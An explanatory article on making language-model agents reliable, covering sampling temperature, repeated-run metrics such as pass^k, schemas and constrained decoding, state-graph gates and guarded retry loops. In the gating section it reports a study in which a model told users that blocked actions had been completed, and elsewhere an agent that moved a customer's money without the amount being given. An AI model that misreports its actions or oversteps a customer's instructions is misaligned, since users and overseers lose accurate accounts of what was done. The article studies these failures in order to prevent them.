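# Controlling errors from random variation in language-model agents: limits set beforehand and checks made afterwards

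## How agents work and why their outputs vary

An agent is a large language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Companies use agents to write code, search databases and send emails. The same agent can handle the same task differently each time, and some attempts go wrong. Engineers address this with methods similar to those of control engineering, which aims to keep a system's output near what its operator wants. They limit the model's choices beforehand, check its work afterwards, compare several attempts, or restrict which results may take effect.

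An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on another, even when the tools and settings are the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. An agent built on Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download, was repeatedly asked to add a method to Django's Paginator, which splits a long list into pages. The method would let a program step through those pages directly. Two of the runs began with the same 93 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and searched a single file, while the other continued "Let me check the Django source code" and searched a whole directory. The first run found the right file but failed because it put the new method in a place that broke Python's syntax. The second put the method in the right place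 and passed. One pair of runs can't prove that the wording at token 94 decided the outcome.

A language model only produces text, so other software has to act on that text. The software sends the model its instructions, the task and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. In the Django runs, the tool was a command line and the value was a search command. The software executes the call, adds the result to the record of everything so far, and sends the whole record back to the model. This repeats until the model responds without calling a tool or the software reaches a limit, which was ten rounds in Yagubyan's *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026). One of the simplest tasks in that paper is to find Alice's email address and tell her that a meeting has moved, which takes one call to look up the contact and another to send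 the message.

Engineers use "harness" to mean everything in an agent except the model: the prompts, tools, checks, limits and the code that runs the loop. Birgitta Böckeler writes this as "Agent = Model + Harness" in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026).

### How a model picks a token

At each position in the text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model divides each score by a number called the temperature, then converts the results into probabilities with the softmax function. This function raises *e* to the power of each divided score and scales the resulting values so that they sum to one. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model computes scores for the next position.

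*GenAI and GraphRAG*, a course from the database company Neo4j, illustrates this with three candidate words. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At 0.5 they are less even, at 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and at 2 they are more even, at 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. The order of the candidates stays the same because every score is divided by the same positive number. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the model choose its top candidate more often, whether or not that candidate is right. By convention, temperature zero means always taking the top-scoring token. Outputs can differ even then, as they did in the Django runs, because small rounding differences in the servers' arithmetic can change which token scores highest.

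Engineers can't change the temperature on many recent models. According to Real Python, a programming tutorial site, Anthropic's developer interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. An error message that a user posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that a GPT-5 model accepts only the default of 1. With models like these, engineers can only address variation in the harness.

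### Variation, systematic error and harmless difference

Variation in an agent's outputs and error are different things, as one task in *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) shows. *Bank-World* tested four recent models on 50 simulated banking tasks, running each model on each task eight times. In this task, the agent must divide a partnership's assets among Ava, Ben and Cora, who hold shares of 40%, 35% and 25%. There is $40,000 in cash to pay out, and the partners have already received $19,000 in securities, including $7,000 for Ava. Ava also holds the right to collect an unpaid $275 debt, which isn't cash but counts towards her share. She is therefore due $16,435 in cash, which is 40% of the $59,275 total, less the $7,000 in securities and the $275 debt already assigned to her.

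Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol paid that amount in all eight runs. Gemini 4 Argon paid $16,600 in all eight, the figure you get by leaving out the $275. This is a systematic error, a mistake the model makes on most or all runs. A check that only compared answers across runs would have rated Gemini as highly as Claude. Grok 4.7 also made a systematic error, repeating the same wrong payments in seven runs, and its only variation was the eighth run, in which it made the right ones.

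Run-to-run variation, meaning any difference between runs that start from the same task, tools and settings, does more obvious damage in another of Rupawalla's tasks. A customer has sold a truck and wants to keep part of the proceeds for payroll, but hasn't said how much. In one run Grok 4.7 asked, waited, and set aside the $6,000 the customer then named. In another it noted that nobody had given an amount and moved all $10,105.91 into the customer's operating account anyway. It passed the task in four runs out of eight. (A language model also plays the bank employee who relays the customer's wishes, so some of the variation in tasks of this type may start on that side of the conversation.)

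Much variation is harmless. In a task where a customer was owed $204, one Gemini run considered a single credit and then posted two, of $121 and $83. Rupawalla counts both approaches as valid because the customer gets the full amount either way. In an older group of models, Yagubyan found that the final written answers matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons, even where the runs had called the same tools in the same order. Similarly, an agent may write "Alice" in one run and "alice" in the next, which has no effect if the contact search ignores capitals. A control that forced every run to be identical would put effort into removing differences like these and would leave Gemini's $16,600 unchanged.

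### How small error rates compound

Agents take many steps, so even a small chance of error at each step can make failure likely over a long run. Suppose each step has a 99% chance of going right, the steps are independent, and no error can be repaired. The chance that 100 steps all go right is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That chance rises to about 90% if each step is 99.9% reliable and falls to about 0.6% if each is 95% reliable.

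Something similar happens when a task has several requirements. In the truck sale, Claude Opus 5.5 divided the money correctly in all eight runs, but it reported the status of the truck's title as required in only four and met all the requirements in two.

Both assumptions in the arithmetic matter a good deal. One is that errors are never repaired. If the agent, or a check in its harness, catches and fixes nine errors in ten, the rate of lasting errors falls from 1% per step to 0.1%, and the chance of finishing without one rises from 37% to 90%. Fixing half of them raises it to about 61%. On paper, then, better recovery can help as much as a much better model. But agents don't always recover. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, 20 times each. On average across 14 models, 80% of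 the failed runs contained a tool error, an unmet precondition or a fruitless lookup from which the agent never recovered. That share probably overstates how often these problems caused the failure, because the sorting rule favoured this category when a run fitted more than one. It also covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents recover.

Dependence between steps is harder to reason about because it can raise or lower the share of runs that finish without an error. If a task has 100 steps and each step goes wrong in 1% of runs, 99% of runs are error-free when the same runs go wrong at every step, but none are when each run contains exactly one error. If errors are independent, 37% of runs are error-free, but a real agent's rate need not be close to that.

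Bjarnason and colleagues stress another form of dependence. The model conditions each token on everything before it, so an early difference changes the odds for all that follows, and they expect longer tasks to amplify this effect. If "99%" means the chance that a step goes right *given that every earlier step did*, multiplying those chances gives the exact probability of a flawless run despite this dependence. The harm comes after the first error, when the model is working from a record that contains the mistake, which makes later errors more likely and repair harder.

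### Counting success over repeated runs

An average success rate hides most of this variation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, proposed a measure that shows it, called pass^k (read "pass hat k"). This is the probability that an agent succeeds on *all* of k runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. An older measure from programming, pass@k, is the probability that *at least one* of k runs succeeds. If each run of a task independently succeeds 80% of the time, the chance that all eight of eight runs succeed is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9997%.

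The two measures suit different jobs. One success in k runs may be enough when a program can test the results and keep a good one. Consistent success matters more when an agent handles a customer's refund, because the customer gets the result of only one run and isn't helped if other runs would have got it right.

To estimate pass^k for a task, Yao and colleagues run it n times, count the successes, and calculate the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With six successes in eight runs and k = 2, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate is 54%. Rupawalla points out that using this estimate to predict new runs assumes that runs are independent and that the set-up stays the same.

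An agent's success rate differs from task to task, so raising its average rate to the power k doesn't give the chance that it will succeed in all k runs of a task. In 2024 GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single run. If every task had that success rate, GPT-4o would succeed in all eight runs of a task about 2% of the time, but the measured rate, called pass^8, was about 25%. The rate was higher because GPT-4o passed some tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time.

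Recent models differ widely in this respect. The first two rows of the table below come from Li and colleagues, and the last two come from the *Bank-World* tasks that involve a conversation.

| Model | Tasks and runs | Average success in one run | At least one run succeeds | All runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 507 tasks, 20 runs | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 507 tasks, 20 runs | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% |
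| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25 tasks, 8 runs | 42.5% | 56% | 20% |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 tasks, 8 runs | 36.5% | 88% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 would look equal on a leaderboard that reports single runs. But GPT-6 Astra failed 147 of the 507 tasks in all 20 attempts, while Kimi-K3 failed only 31 in all 20. Most of Kimi-K3's failures occur on only some attempts, so repeated attempts and a reliable way to identify the good ones could in principle raise its score considerably. The same method could raise GPT-6 Astra's score to only about 71%, and the remaining tasks need a different remedy.

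The 46.9% and 17.6% are slightly high because Li and colleagues raise each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 still gets a little over a third of full credit. GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks every time (45.6%) and Kimi-K3 passed 68 (13.4%), so the contrast between them remains.

### Feedforward and feedback

Control engineers distinguish feedforward, which acts before a disturbance affects the output, from feedback, which responds to the output itself. In a home heating system with feedforward, a controller with an outdoor sensor turns the boiler up when the weather gets colder, before the rooms have cooled. With feedback, a thermostat in the living room turns the heat on once the room has dropped below its setting. Only the thermostat responds if somebody leaves a window open, but it does so after the room is already cold.

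Applied to agents, feedforward control shapes or limits the model's choices before it produces an output. Feedback control inspects an output and uses the result to accept, reject or correct it. The airline agent in τ-bench works under both. Its policy document, which sets out rules such as how many bags each class of passenger may check, is feedforward control. The booking tool provides feedback control when it returns an error for a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, and the agent can then try again. The bag allowance appears only in the policy document, so the agent gets no error message if it enters the wrong number of bags to charge for.

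Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, based her April 2026 account of coding agents on this distinction. She calls feedforward controls guides and feedback controls sensors, and divides both by what executes them. Computational controls run as ordinary code; they are fast and give the same result each time. Inferential controls use a language model. They cost more and bring back the variation described above, but they can handle questions of meaning that no fixed rule covers. A file of coding conventions that the model reads before it starts is an inferential guide, and a tool that performs a standard refactoring for the agent is a computational one. A test that fails when one module reaches into another is a computational sensor, and a second model reviewing the code is an inferential one. She particularly likes sensors whose error messages include instructions for the fix,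 since the agent will read them.

Böckeler argues that neither feedback nor feedforward works alone. With feedback only, you get "an agent that keeps repeating the same mistakes". With feedforward only, the agent has rules but gets no feedback on whether they worked. On a Thoughtworks podcast, one of the hosts compared using both to briefing an intern on the house standards and then watching them work. Böckeler partly accepted the comparison. She recalled that a new graduate on her team soon stopped writing functions with too many arguments because a code-analysis tool kept correcting them. You can't count on a model to learn this way, so after a sensor corrects one run's output, the next run may need the same correction. In her scheme, the human has to notice recurring problems and add a guide or a sensor for them.

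She argues this from practice, and her article reports no experiment that removes one half and measures the loss. She also does not apply the argument rigidly to every fault. On the podcast she suggested that a team might delete the guides for a problem that sensors cover well and the model rarely causes, and perhaps restore them if the team moves to a weaker model.

In her view, code checks reliably find duplicated code, missing tests and breaches of structure, but neither kind of sensor reliably finds a misdiagnosed problem or a misunderstood instruction. A test suite gives a pass or fail result, as a computational check does, but if a model wrote the tests, they may confirm behaviour nobody wanted. She calls such suites "half inferential in computational clothing". If the person never said clearly what they wanted, no sensor can establish that the result is correct. The partnership task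 has the same difficulty. A check that the payments add up to $40,000 would have passed all of Gemini's wrong answers, and writing a better check requires already knowing that the unpaid $275 counts towards Ava's share.

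## The case for limiting the model's choices before it acts

A checker can stop an error only if it recognises it, and Böckeler doubts that any sensor reliably recognises a misunderstood instruction. Limits set beforehand can prevent errors without detecting them. For example, if a refund tool has no field for the amount because ordinary code looks up the price, the agent can't enter a wrong amount. Engineers then don't need to write a test for wrong amounts, which might miss some.

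The argument is strongest for actions that nobody can undo. A programmer can reverse an agent's edit to a file, but can't unsend an email and may never recover money paid to the wrong person. A check that runs after such an action can only detect the damage. Even when an action is reversible, a failed attempt uses up a round of the loop and leaves a mistake in the record that the model reads before its next choice.

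These limits range in strictness from software that blocks certain outputs while the model is writing them to a request in the prompt that the model behave in a certain way. One task can show what each kind of limit removes. Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The order contained the $48 kettle and a $30 toaster. The agent can look up orders, check whether an item is eligible for a refund, pay refunds and send emails. Its refund tool takes an order number, an amount and a reason. The agent could write the amount in words, type $480, pick the wrong order, promise a refund without paying it, pay before checking eligibility, pay twice, or refund the toaster.

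### Blocking tokens that would break the format

Constrained decoding is the tightest limit. At each step of generation, it blocks every token that would break a required format. The format usually comes from a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and values an output may contain. The schema for the refund tool would list its three fields and require the amount to be a number. Developers usually write schemas for JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields inside braces, such as `{"amount": 48}`.

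Software first translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for producing valid text. A parser then tracks the output's position in the grammar as the model generates text. If the format is flat, like a form with a fixed list of blanks, the parser can be a state machine that records only which blank it has reached. JSON allows braces inside braces, so its parser also keeps a stack, a list of everything the output has opened and not yet closed. A closing brace is valid only if the latest item on that list is an open brace.

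Before each token, the parser works out which tokens are valid. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines a token as valid if the output so far, plus that token, can be extended to a complete valid output. The software sets every other token's score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. It then divides each valid token's original probability by the total original probability of all the valid tokens. The software draws a token from these new probabilities, the parser moves forward, and the process repeats until the output is complete.

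Suppose the model has just written `{"amount": ` and only five tokens have any real chance of coming next. The figures are an illustration.

| Next token | Probability before masking | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|
| an opening quotation mark | 50% | 0% |
| 48 | 30% | 75% |
| forty | 10% | 0% |
| 30 | 8% | 20% |
| 78 | 2% | 5% |

The quotation mark would start a piece of text where the schema requires a number, and "forty" isn't a number in JSON, so masking removes both. The remaining probabilities all grow by a factor of 2.5, including those of the toaster's price and the price of the whole order. The right amount is still three times as likely as the two wrong ones combined. Masking therefore enforces the format but doesn't favor right amounts over wrong ones. Researchers disagree about whether it makes answers less accurate.

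Speed used to be an obstacle, because a parser that tests every token separately has to run about 128,000 tests per step for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3. Li, Dong and colleagues analyse the grammar in advance, so they can compute the complete mask by inspecting the parser's stack once. Their method computes masks up to 700 times faster than earlier methods for programming languages and up to 30 times faster for JSON, and the model then writes almost as fast as it does without a constraint. Preparing a complex grammar can still take significant time. Some earlier software saved time with an approximation that lets certain invalid tokens through, so not every implementation guarantees that the output follows the grammar.

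Developers who use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models turn masking on by adding `strict: true` to a tool's definition. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs the number of passengers as a whole number. Claude might otherwise send the word "two" or a 2 in quotation marks, but with the setting on, the system always receives a plain 2. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a GPT-4o model with masking followed complex schemas in 100% of tests, while an older GPT-4 model did so in less than 40%. OpenAI had also trained its models to understand complicated schemas better, so masking may not explain the whole gap.

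The guarantee has exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a reply may not fit the schema if Claude refuses the request for safety reasons or reaches its length limit, and a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, if a developer leaves out the strict setting, the company's newer interface tries to convert the schema to a strict one. If it can't, it continues without the guarantee and marks the tool `strict: false` in the response. This exception is easier to overlook, and an engineer who doesn't check that field may wrongly assume the guarantee applies.

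Even a perfect mask enforces only what its grammar expresses. OpenAI lets developers supply their own grammars, and its example for timestamps accepts any month followed by one or two digits, so "February 31st 2026 at 10AM" would pass. In the shop, masking stops the agent from writing the amount in words, but it can't rule out $480, which is a valid number.

### Checking values before the tool runs

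A schema can also limit the size of a number. With a maximum of $200, the agent can't refund $480. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* lists minimum and maximum values as supported features. Anthropic's interface doesn't support them, but developers can list every allowed value instead, as Anthropic does in an example that allows 1 to 10 passengers. Listing every price in a range would be impractical, so ordinary code has to check the number after the model writes the call. This check is technically feedback control, because it inspects an output, but it runs before any refund is issued.

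*Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) reports that language models regularly send scientific instruments well-formed commands with impossible values, such as a command to tilt an electron microscope's stage by 95°. In the paper's software, every tool has a schema with physical ranges, such as −80° to 80° for tilt and 0.001 to 60 seconds for exposure. The software checks each call against these ranges before it contacts the instrument. If a value is out of range, the software returns an error that names the field and the rule, however the model worded its request.

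Their 120 tests that need neither an instrument nor a language model all passed. They ran everything on a simulator, so the results show that the checks work as written but not how much damage the checks would prevent in a laboratory. They describe the property as "bounded execution at the tool boundary, not safety", because a permitted range can't replace an instrument's own interlocks or a model of how the beam damages a specimen.

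A fixed range is just as imprecise in the shop. The $200 ceiling stops a refund of $480 but allows one of $78, which would refund the toaster as well. Code can catch that error by comparing the amount with the price of the item. Better still, the engineer can remove the amount field. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in values that their code already knows. In its example, an earlier menu has already settled which order the customer means, so the refund tool should have no field for the order, and code should supply the number. OpenAI also recommends designing tools so that invalid combinations are impossible. A light-switch tool with separate fields for "on" and "off" allows a call that sets both to true, which a single field with two possible values would prevent.

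Following this advice, the shop's engineer could replace the order number and the amount with one field for the item, limited to the products in this customer's order. Code would look up the price. The agent could then no longer pick the wrong order or pay $480 or $78, so those errors would not need to be checked for. It could still pick the wrong product from the order, such as the toaster.

### Making the model call a tool

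None of this helps if the model tells the customer that a refund is on its way but never calls the tool. By default, OpenAI's models can call any number of tools or none. Developers can instead require at least one call, require a particular tool, or restrict the model to some of its tools. They can also turn off parallel calls so that the model makes at most one call per turn. This prevents it from issuing two refunds at once, but it could still issue the second on the next turn.

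Anthropic's *Define tools* describes similar settings. The interface forces a tool call by writing the beginning of it into the model's reply, so the model can't explain itself first. A newer version of the document lists Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 among the models that return an error when a developer tries to force a call. Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 still accept forced calls, but they skip the reasoning they would otherwise do first.

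For models that do not support forced tool calls, Anthropic recommends letting the model decide whether to call a tool and making the tools strict. This guarantees that any call is well formed, but not that the model makes one. An engineer who needs a guarantee that the action follows the decision can have code carry it out. The model returns its decision in a fixed format, such as an item and a yes or no, and the harness pays the refund whenever the decision is yes.

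Forcing a tool call also works only if the engineer knows which tool is right at that moment. A harness that forced the refund tool on the customer's first message would make the agent issue the refund before it had looked up the order. The harness therefore needs to track the task's progress.

### Fixing which step may follow

In a state graph, the engineer defines the stages of a task and the permitted moves between them, and code controls the moves. In LangGraph, an open-source library for building agents, each stage is a function called a node, and the nodes read and update a shared record called the state. An edge leads from one node to the next. At a conditional edge, a function the engineer wrote reads the state and picks the next node.

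The refund graph might have nodes for reading the message, looking up the order, checking eligibility, paying, and replying. Only the eligibility check leads to payment, and only if its recorded result is "eligible". Payment leads only to the reply. The model still picks the item and writes the reply, but within that run it can't pay before the check or pay twice. This protection depends on where the engineer puts the tools. If the model can also call the refund tool from the reply node, the graph no longer controls payments.

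Salesforce has built a language for writing such rules, Agent Script, into Agentforce, its platform for business agents. According to Salesforce's *Doomprompting Won’t Get You Predictable AI Agents*, a model previously chose the topic of each conversation and then each action, and developers could not make one action always follow another. With Agent Script they can write if/then conditions, put actions in a fixed order, and run actions before the model starts reasoning. A user can type "Always run account lookup immediately" and the editor will offer to convert the sentence into script. The platform then compiles the script into the graph that it runs. Salesforce argues that agents follow written instructions 95% of the time and that a 5% failure rate is too high for order returns, but it gives no data to support the 95% figure.

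Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) provide better evidence in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*. They simulated 44-turn conversations in which a user directs an agent through a purchasing project, asks for steps out of order, cancels one and sometimes mentions a step that is already finished. The agent should do each step once unless the user orders a repeat, and a conversation counts as a success only if the agent gets every step right. They compared four arrangements, in which the agent worked from the conversation alone, an accurate checklist of finished and blocked steps, a one-line instruction that a state machine produced each turn, or that instruction plus a gate that refused any forbidden action.

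On ten-step projects, the model Qwen3-235B succeeded in 38% of episodes with the conversation alone, 55% with the checklist, 84% with the instructions and 98% with the gate. In one episode, the agent with the checklist ordered an insurance certificate again after the user mentioned it, even though the list showed that step as done. When the model reasoned before each turn, the gaps were smaller, with success rates of 80%, 80%, 88% and 95% in the same order. The gate's lead over the instructions also depends partly on scoring, since it stopped being statistically significant for this model when the scorer ignored order codes that the agent had quoted while declining to act.

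A gate can refuse an action but can't make the agent take one, so most of the remaining errors were omissions. Refusals also misled users. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, gave users the impression that 70 of 86 refused actions had been completed. In the shop, the customer would hear that the refund had gone through when the gate had blocked it. Telling the agent about the refusal in the same turn eliminated these false reports.

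Zhang and colleagues also built a gate from the airline policy in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54% but made no difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted a forbidden action. How much a gate helps therefore depends on how often the agent makes errors that the gate can block.

### Approving a plan before any tool runs

A fixed graph suits tasks that always have the same structure. But a customer might want a refund for one item, a replacement for another and a change of address, a combination the engineer didn't include in the graph. For such requests, the engineer can let the model propose the steps but require the whole plan to fit a schema before any tool runs.

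Such a plan is a list in which each entry names a tool, its inputs and any earlier entries whose results it uses. Masking can ensure that the list is well formed. Code can then apply rules that span several steps: every refund must follow an eligibility check for the same item, no item may be refunded twice, and the confirmation email must come last. Checking each call separately would miss a double refund if each payment looked valid on its own. If the plan breaks a rule, the harness rejects it before any step runs. If the plan passes, code carries out the steps, and the model cannot add any.

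The drawback is that the model plans before it sees any results. If the order record shows that a colleague refunded the kettle yesterday, the approved plan is out of date. The engineer has to allow for such cases in the schema or let the model plan again, which restores some of the freedom the plan removed. The model can also write a valid plan for the wrong goal, and researchers have had to test separately whether graphs and plan schemas make agents more accurate or only more uniform.

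An engineer could also save a successful plan and reuse it for the next customer. Compiled AI goes further by having a model write a program for the task once. Engineers test the program, which then runs without the model, so there is no random variation from sampling. Any mistake in the program becomes a systematic error that affects every customer it applies to until somebody fixes it, but the mistake is easier to track down because it can be reproduced. The program also handles only the inputs its code covers. It could process a form on which the customer ticks "kettle" and "damaged", but it would need a model to read an email about a cracked kettle, and that reading could vary from run to run.

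### Written instructions and examples

Instructions are the loosest limit. They change the scores that the model gives to tokens but never set a score to minus infinity, so every error stays possible. However, they can target errors that no schema, range or graph above could rule out. For example, the instruction "refund only the item that the customer says is faulty" can make the model less likely to refund the toaster.

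OpenAI suggests that developers apply an "intern test" to tool descriptions by asking whether a person could use the tool correctly with only the information the model receives. If not, they should add answers to the questions that person would ask. OpenAI also recommends examples, especially for recurring errors, but warns that they may make reasoning models perform worse. dos Reis and Dravid's microscope software can give the agent instructions for a whole procedure, listing the steps of a common experiment, such as aligning the beam, in order. The agent receives this list as text, whereas the software enforces the ranges on each call.

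Zhang and colleagues tested how reliably models follow instructions. With the conversation alone, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 38% of episodes when the project description said to do each step only once, and in 27% when it didn't. Direct orders worked better. On larger projects, when the state machine reported that a step was blocked, cancelled or already done, Qwen3.6-35B complied 85% of the time, Qwen3-235B 95%, and the stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro every time, though in a smaller sample. A 95% rate may be good enough for instructions about tone of voice, but an agent handling refunds at that rate would ignore one in twenty orders not to pay.

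### A trial of schemas as tool descriptions

Developers can also give the model a schema to read, without masking. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) reports a pilot study of whether this helps. The agent diagnosed faults in a simulated software system, using tools that searched logs, read measurements and ran tests. It received the rules for these tools as prose, as JSON schemas, or as JSON schemas with detailed error messages after each malformed call. The prose and the schemas were generated from a single source so that neither contained extra information.

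The experiment used a compressed version of Qwen2.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters and is tiny by current standards. The model attempted eight tasks three times in each condition, with limits of 3, 5, 8 and 12 steps. Twelve runs timed out and were excluded, leaving 276.

| Average per run | Prose | Schemas | Schemas and detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
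| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that didn't help with the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With schemas, malformed and failed calls together fell by 2.21 per run, while unhelpful calls rose by 2.10. The schemas seem to have turned badly formed calls into well-formed ones that were no more useful, though the averages don't show what happened to individual calls. The detailed error messages made no difference to these averages.

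The model completed no task in any condition, so the pilot can't show whether schemas would help a model capable of the work. It does show that an agent can make fewer malformed tool calls without getting better at choosing which call to make. Malformed calls fell by 31%, so an engineer who tracked only that figure would have seen an improvement even though the agent still failed every task.

### The designer has to foresee the permitted cases

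Suppose the crack in the kettle is only a scratch, and the customer would rather keep the kettle and get $10 back. The shop's manager would happily agree. But the improved refund tool takes only an item and always pays its full price, so the restriction that prevents the agent from refunding a wrong amount also prevents it from making this $10 payment.

A schema can also lead the model to record something false. Suppose the refund tool requires a reason and allows only "damaged", "late" and "wrong item", but another customer is returning a kettle because it is too loud. If the model calls the tool, it has to pick one of the three, and the false reason passes every format check. OpenAI warns that a model will always try to fit the schema, and may invent values when the input is unrelated to it. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values in such cases, which the schema has to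 allow. In strict mode every field is required, but a developer can let a field hold "null", meaning no value.

Salesforce had the same difficulty with its own customer-service agent. According to Salesforce's *The “Intern” in the Machine*, the agent at first recommended competitors' software to customers. The company banned it from mentioning any other company's product, which made it useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Salesforce then replaced the ban with a looser instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. It reports that this worked but gives no figures. A ban on names is easy to enforce, but it blocks help with using a rival's product as well as recommendations to buy one.

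Enforcing a mistaken judgement can be worse than enforcing nothing. Zhang and colleagues also tried their gates on PM-Bench, a test in which the agent has to notice from ordinary text when an action is due. A record of finished steps can't show this, so one version of the gate used another model call to judge it. With Qwen3.6-35B, this gate refused about 22 actions per run, 17 of which were due. The agent scored 63% with the conversation alone, 55% with this gate, and 72% when it was shown the record without a gate.

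A common precaution is to give the agent a fallback, such as an "other" option that passes the case to a member of staff. A staff member could then give the customer with the scratched kettle the $10. This adds work for the staff, and it still depends on the model selecting the fallback when no other option fits the request.

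## The case for checking outputs and sending errors back

If the agent could enter any amount, it could have offered $10 to the customer with the scratched kettle. Ordinary code can check each proposed payment before any money moves and reject any that exceeds the item's price, so the engineer doesn't have to list every acceptable payment in advance. People often can't foresee every good way to do a task but can state the requirements a good result must meet. For example, a test of the Django method can accept any version that works.

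Checking an answer also often takes less time than producing one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 works takes seconds. In Cui, Scotti and Mirandola's *CVE2AP* (2026), language models turned descriptions of software flaws into formal models of an attack. A planning program then checked each formal model for errors in milliseconds, which was negligible compared with the time the language model took to write it.

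Checks can also reveal errors that nobody predicted. A limit on refund amounts stops only the errors its designer had in mind, but running a program exposes a crash whatever its cause. In the failed Django run, the agent put its method in a place that broke Python's syntax. Nobody had to anticipate that mistake, because Python reports any syntax error when it tries to load the file.

### The retry loop

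Thompson (2025), in *Managing the Stochastic*, sets out the process as an algorithm. Each step of a task has a check, which Thompson calls a guard, and a limit on attempts. Code then does the following:

1. If the step has used all its attempts, stop and report failure.
2. Ask the model for an output, giving it the instructions and any feedback on this step so far.
3. Run the guard, which returns a pass or a fail with an explanation.
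4. After a fail, add the rejected output and the explanation to what the model reads, and return to line 1.
5. After a pass, clear the feedback, reset the count and move to the next step.

The model can't mark a step finished, because only the guard can move the task forward. Clearing the feedback keeps one step's mistakes out of the record the model reads during the next step. When the attempts run out, the harness can also pass the case to a person. In the shop, a staff member would receive the rejected refunds and the reason for each rejection.

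Thompson also calculates how many attempts a task needs. Suppose each attempt has at least a chance *p* of passing the guard, whatever happened on earlier attempts. The chance that *R* attempts all fail is then at most (1 − *p*)^*R*. With *p* at 60% and three attempts, that is 6.4%. For a task with *K* steps to pass every guard with probability *δ*, the limit on attempts per step must satisfy

*R* ≥ ln(1 − *δ*^(1/*K*)) / ln(1 − *p*).

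A ten-step task with a target of 95% therefore needs six attempts per step. Thompson expects the real failure rate to be lower, because the model learns from the feedback. But a model that makes a systematic error has a *p* close to zero, and retrying helps only if the error message leads it to a different answer. The formula also counts every output that passes the guard as a success, though some may still be wrong.

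In Thompson's experiment, 13 models with between 1.3 and 15 billion parameters wrote three small programs, 50 times each. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B wrote a working cache that discards its least recently used item in 48% of runs with a single attempt, and in 98% with a loop that sent back error messages and let it retry. Much of this gain could come from the extra attempts alone. If each of three attempts independently succeeded 48% of the time, at least one would succeed 86% of the time. Thompson did not test a loop that retried without error messages, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the messages from that of the extra attempts.

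The largest gain is harder to interpret. StarCoder2 never wrote a working password validator in one attempt but did so in 66% of runs with the loop. Those runs averaged 0.84 retries. If every first attempt had failed and been retried, the average would be at least one, so some runs must have either passed first time or ended early. The smallest DeepSeek-Coder failed every run of every task with or without the loop, and Phi4-Mini's success rate on the cache task fell from 60% to 58% with it. For models that could follow the instructions, the loop cost 1.2 to 2.1 times as much as a single attempt.

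### What the error message should contain

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) reports an experiment that varied only the feedback and kept the limit on attempts fixed. Two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, played 50 text adventure games, each with three rooms, four objects and a two-step quest. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the software carried it out from the start of the game. If a command was impossible at that point, the model received an error message and could write another plan, up to a total of four per game.

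In one game, the plan was to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so "open chest" failed. Ray and Goyal compared four kinds of feedback for such failures:

- The plain error stated that command 1 wasn't admissible. The software counts from zero, so this meant the second command.
- A short record in JSON gave the position of the failed command and its text, "open chest".
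- A prose message gave the same position and text, and listed 12 commands that the game would accept at that point, including "take spork from type 4 chest".
- A full record in JSON contained the same information as the prose message, plus a label for the type of failure.

After receiving the full record, the model planned to go east, examine the chest and "take spork from type 4 chest". This plan won the game. The original plan contained only "take spork", so the list also supplied the full wording of a command the game accepts.

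| Feedback after a failed plan | Games won by Qwen | Games won by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | 14 of 50 (28%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Position and rejected command | 18 (36%) | 9 (18%) |
| The same plus valid alternatives, in prose | 35 (70%) | 29 (58%) |
| The same plus valid alternatives, in JSON | 36 (72%) | 29 (58%) |

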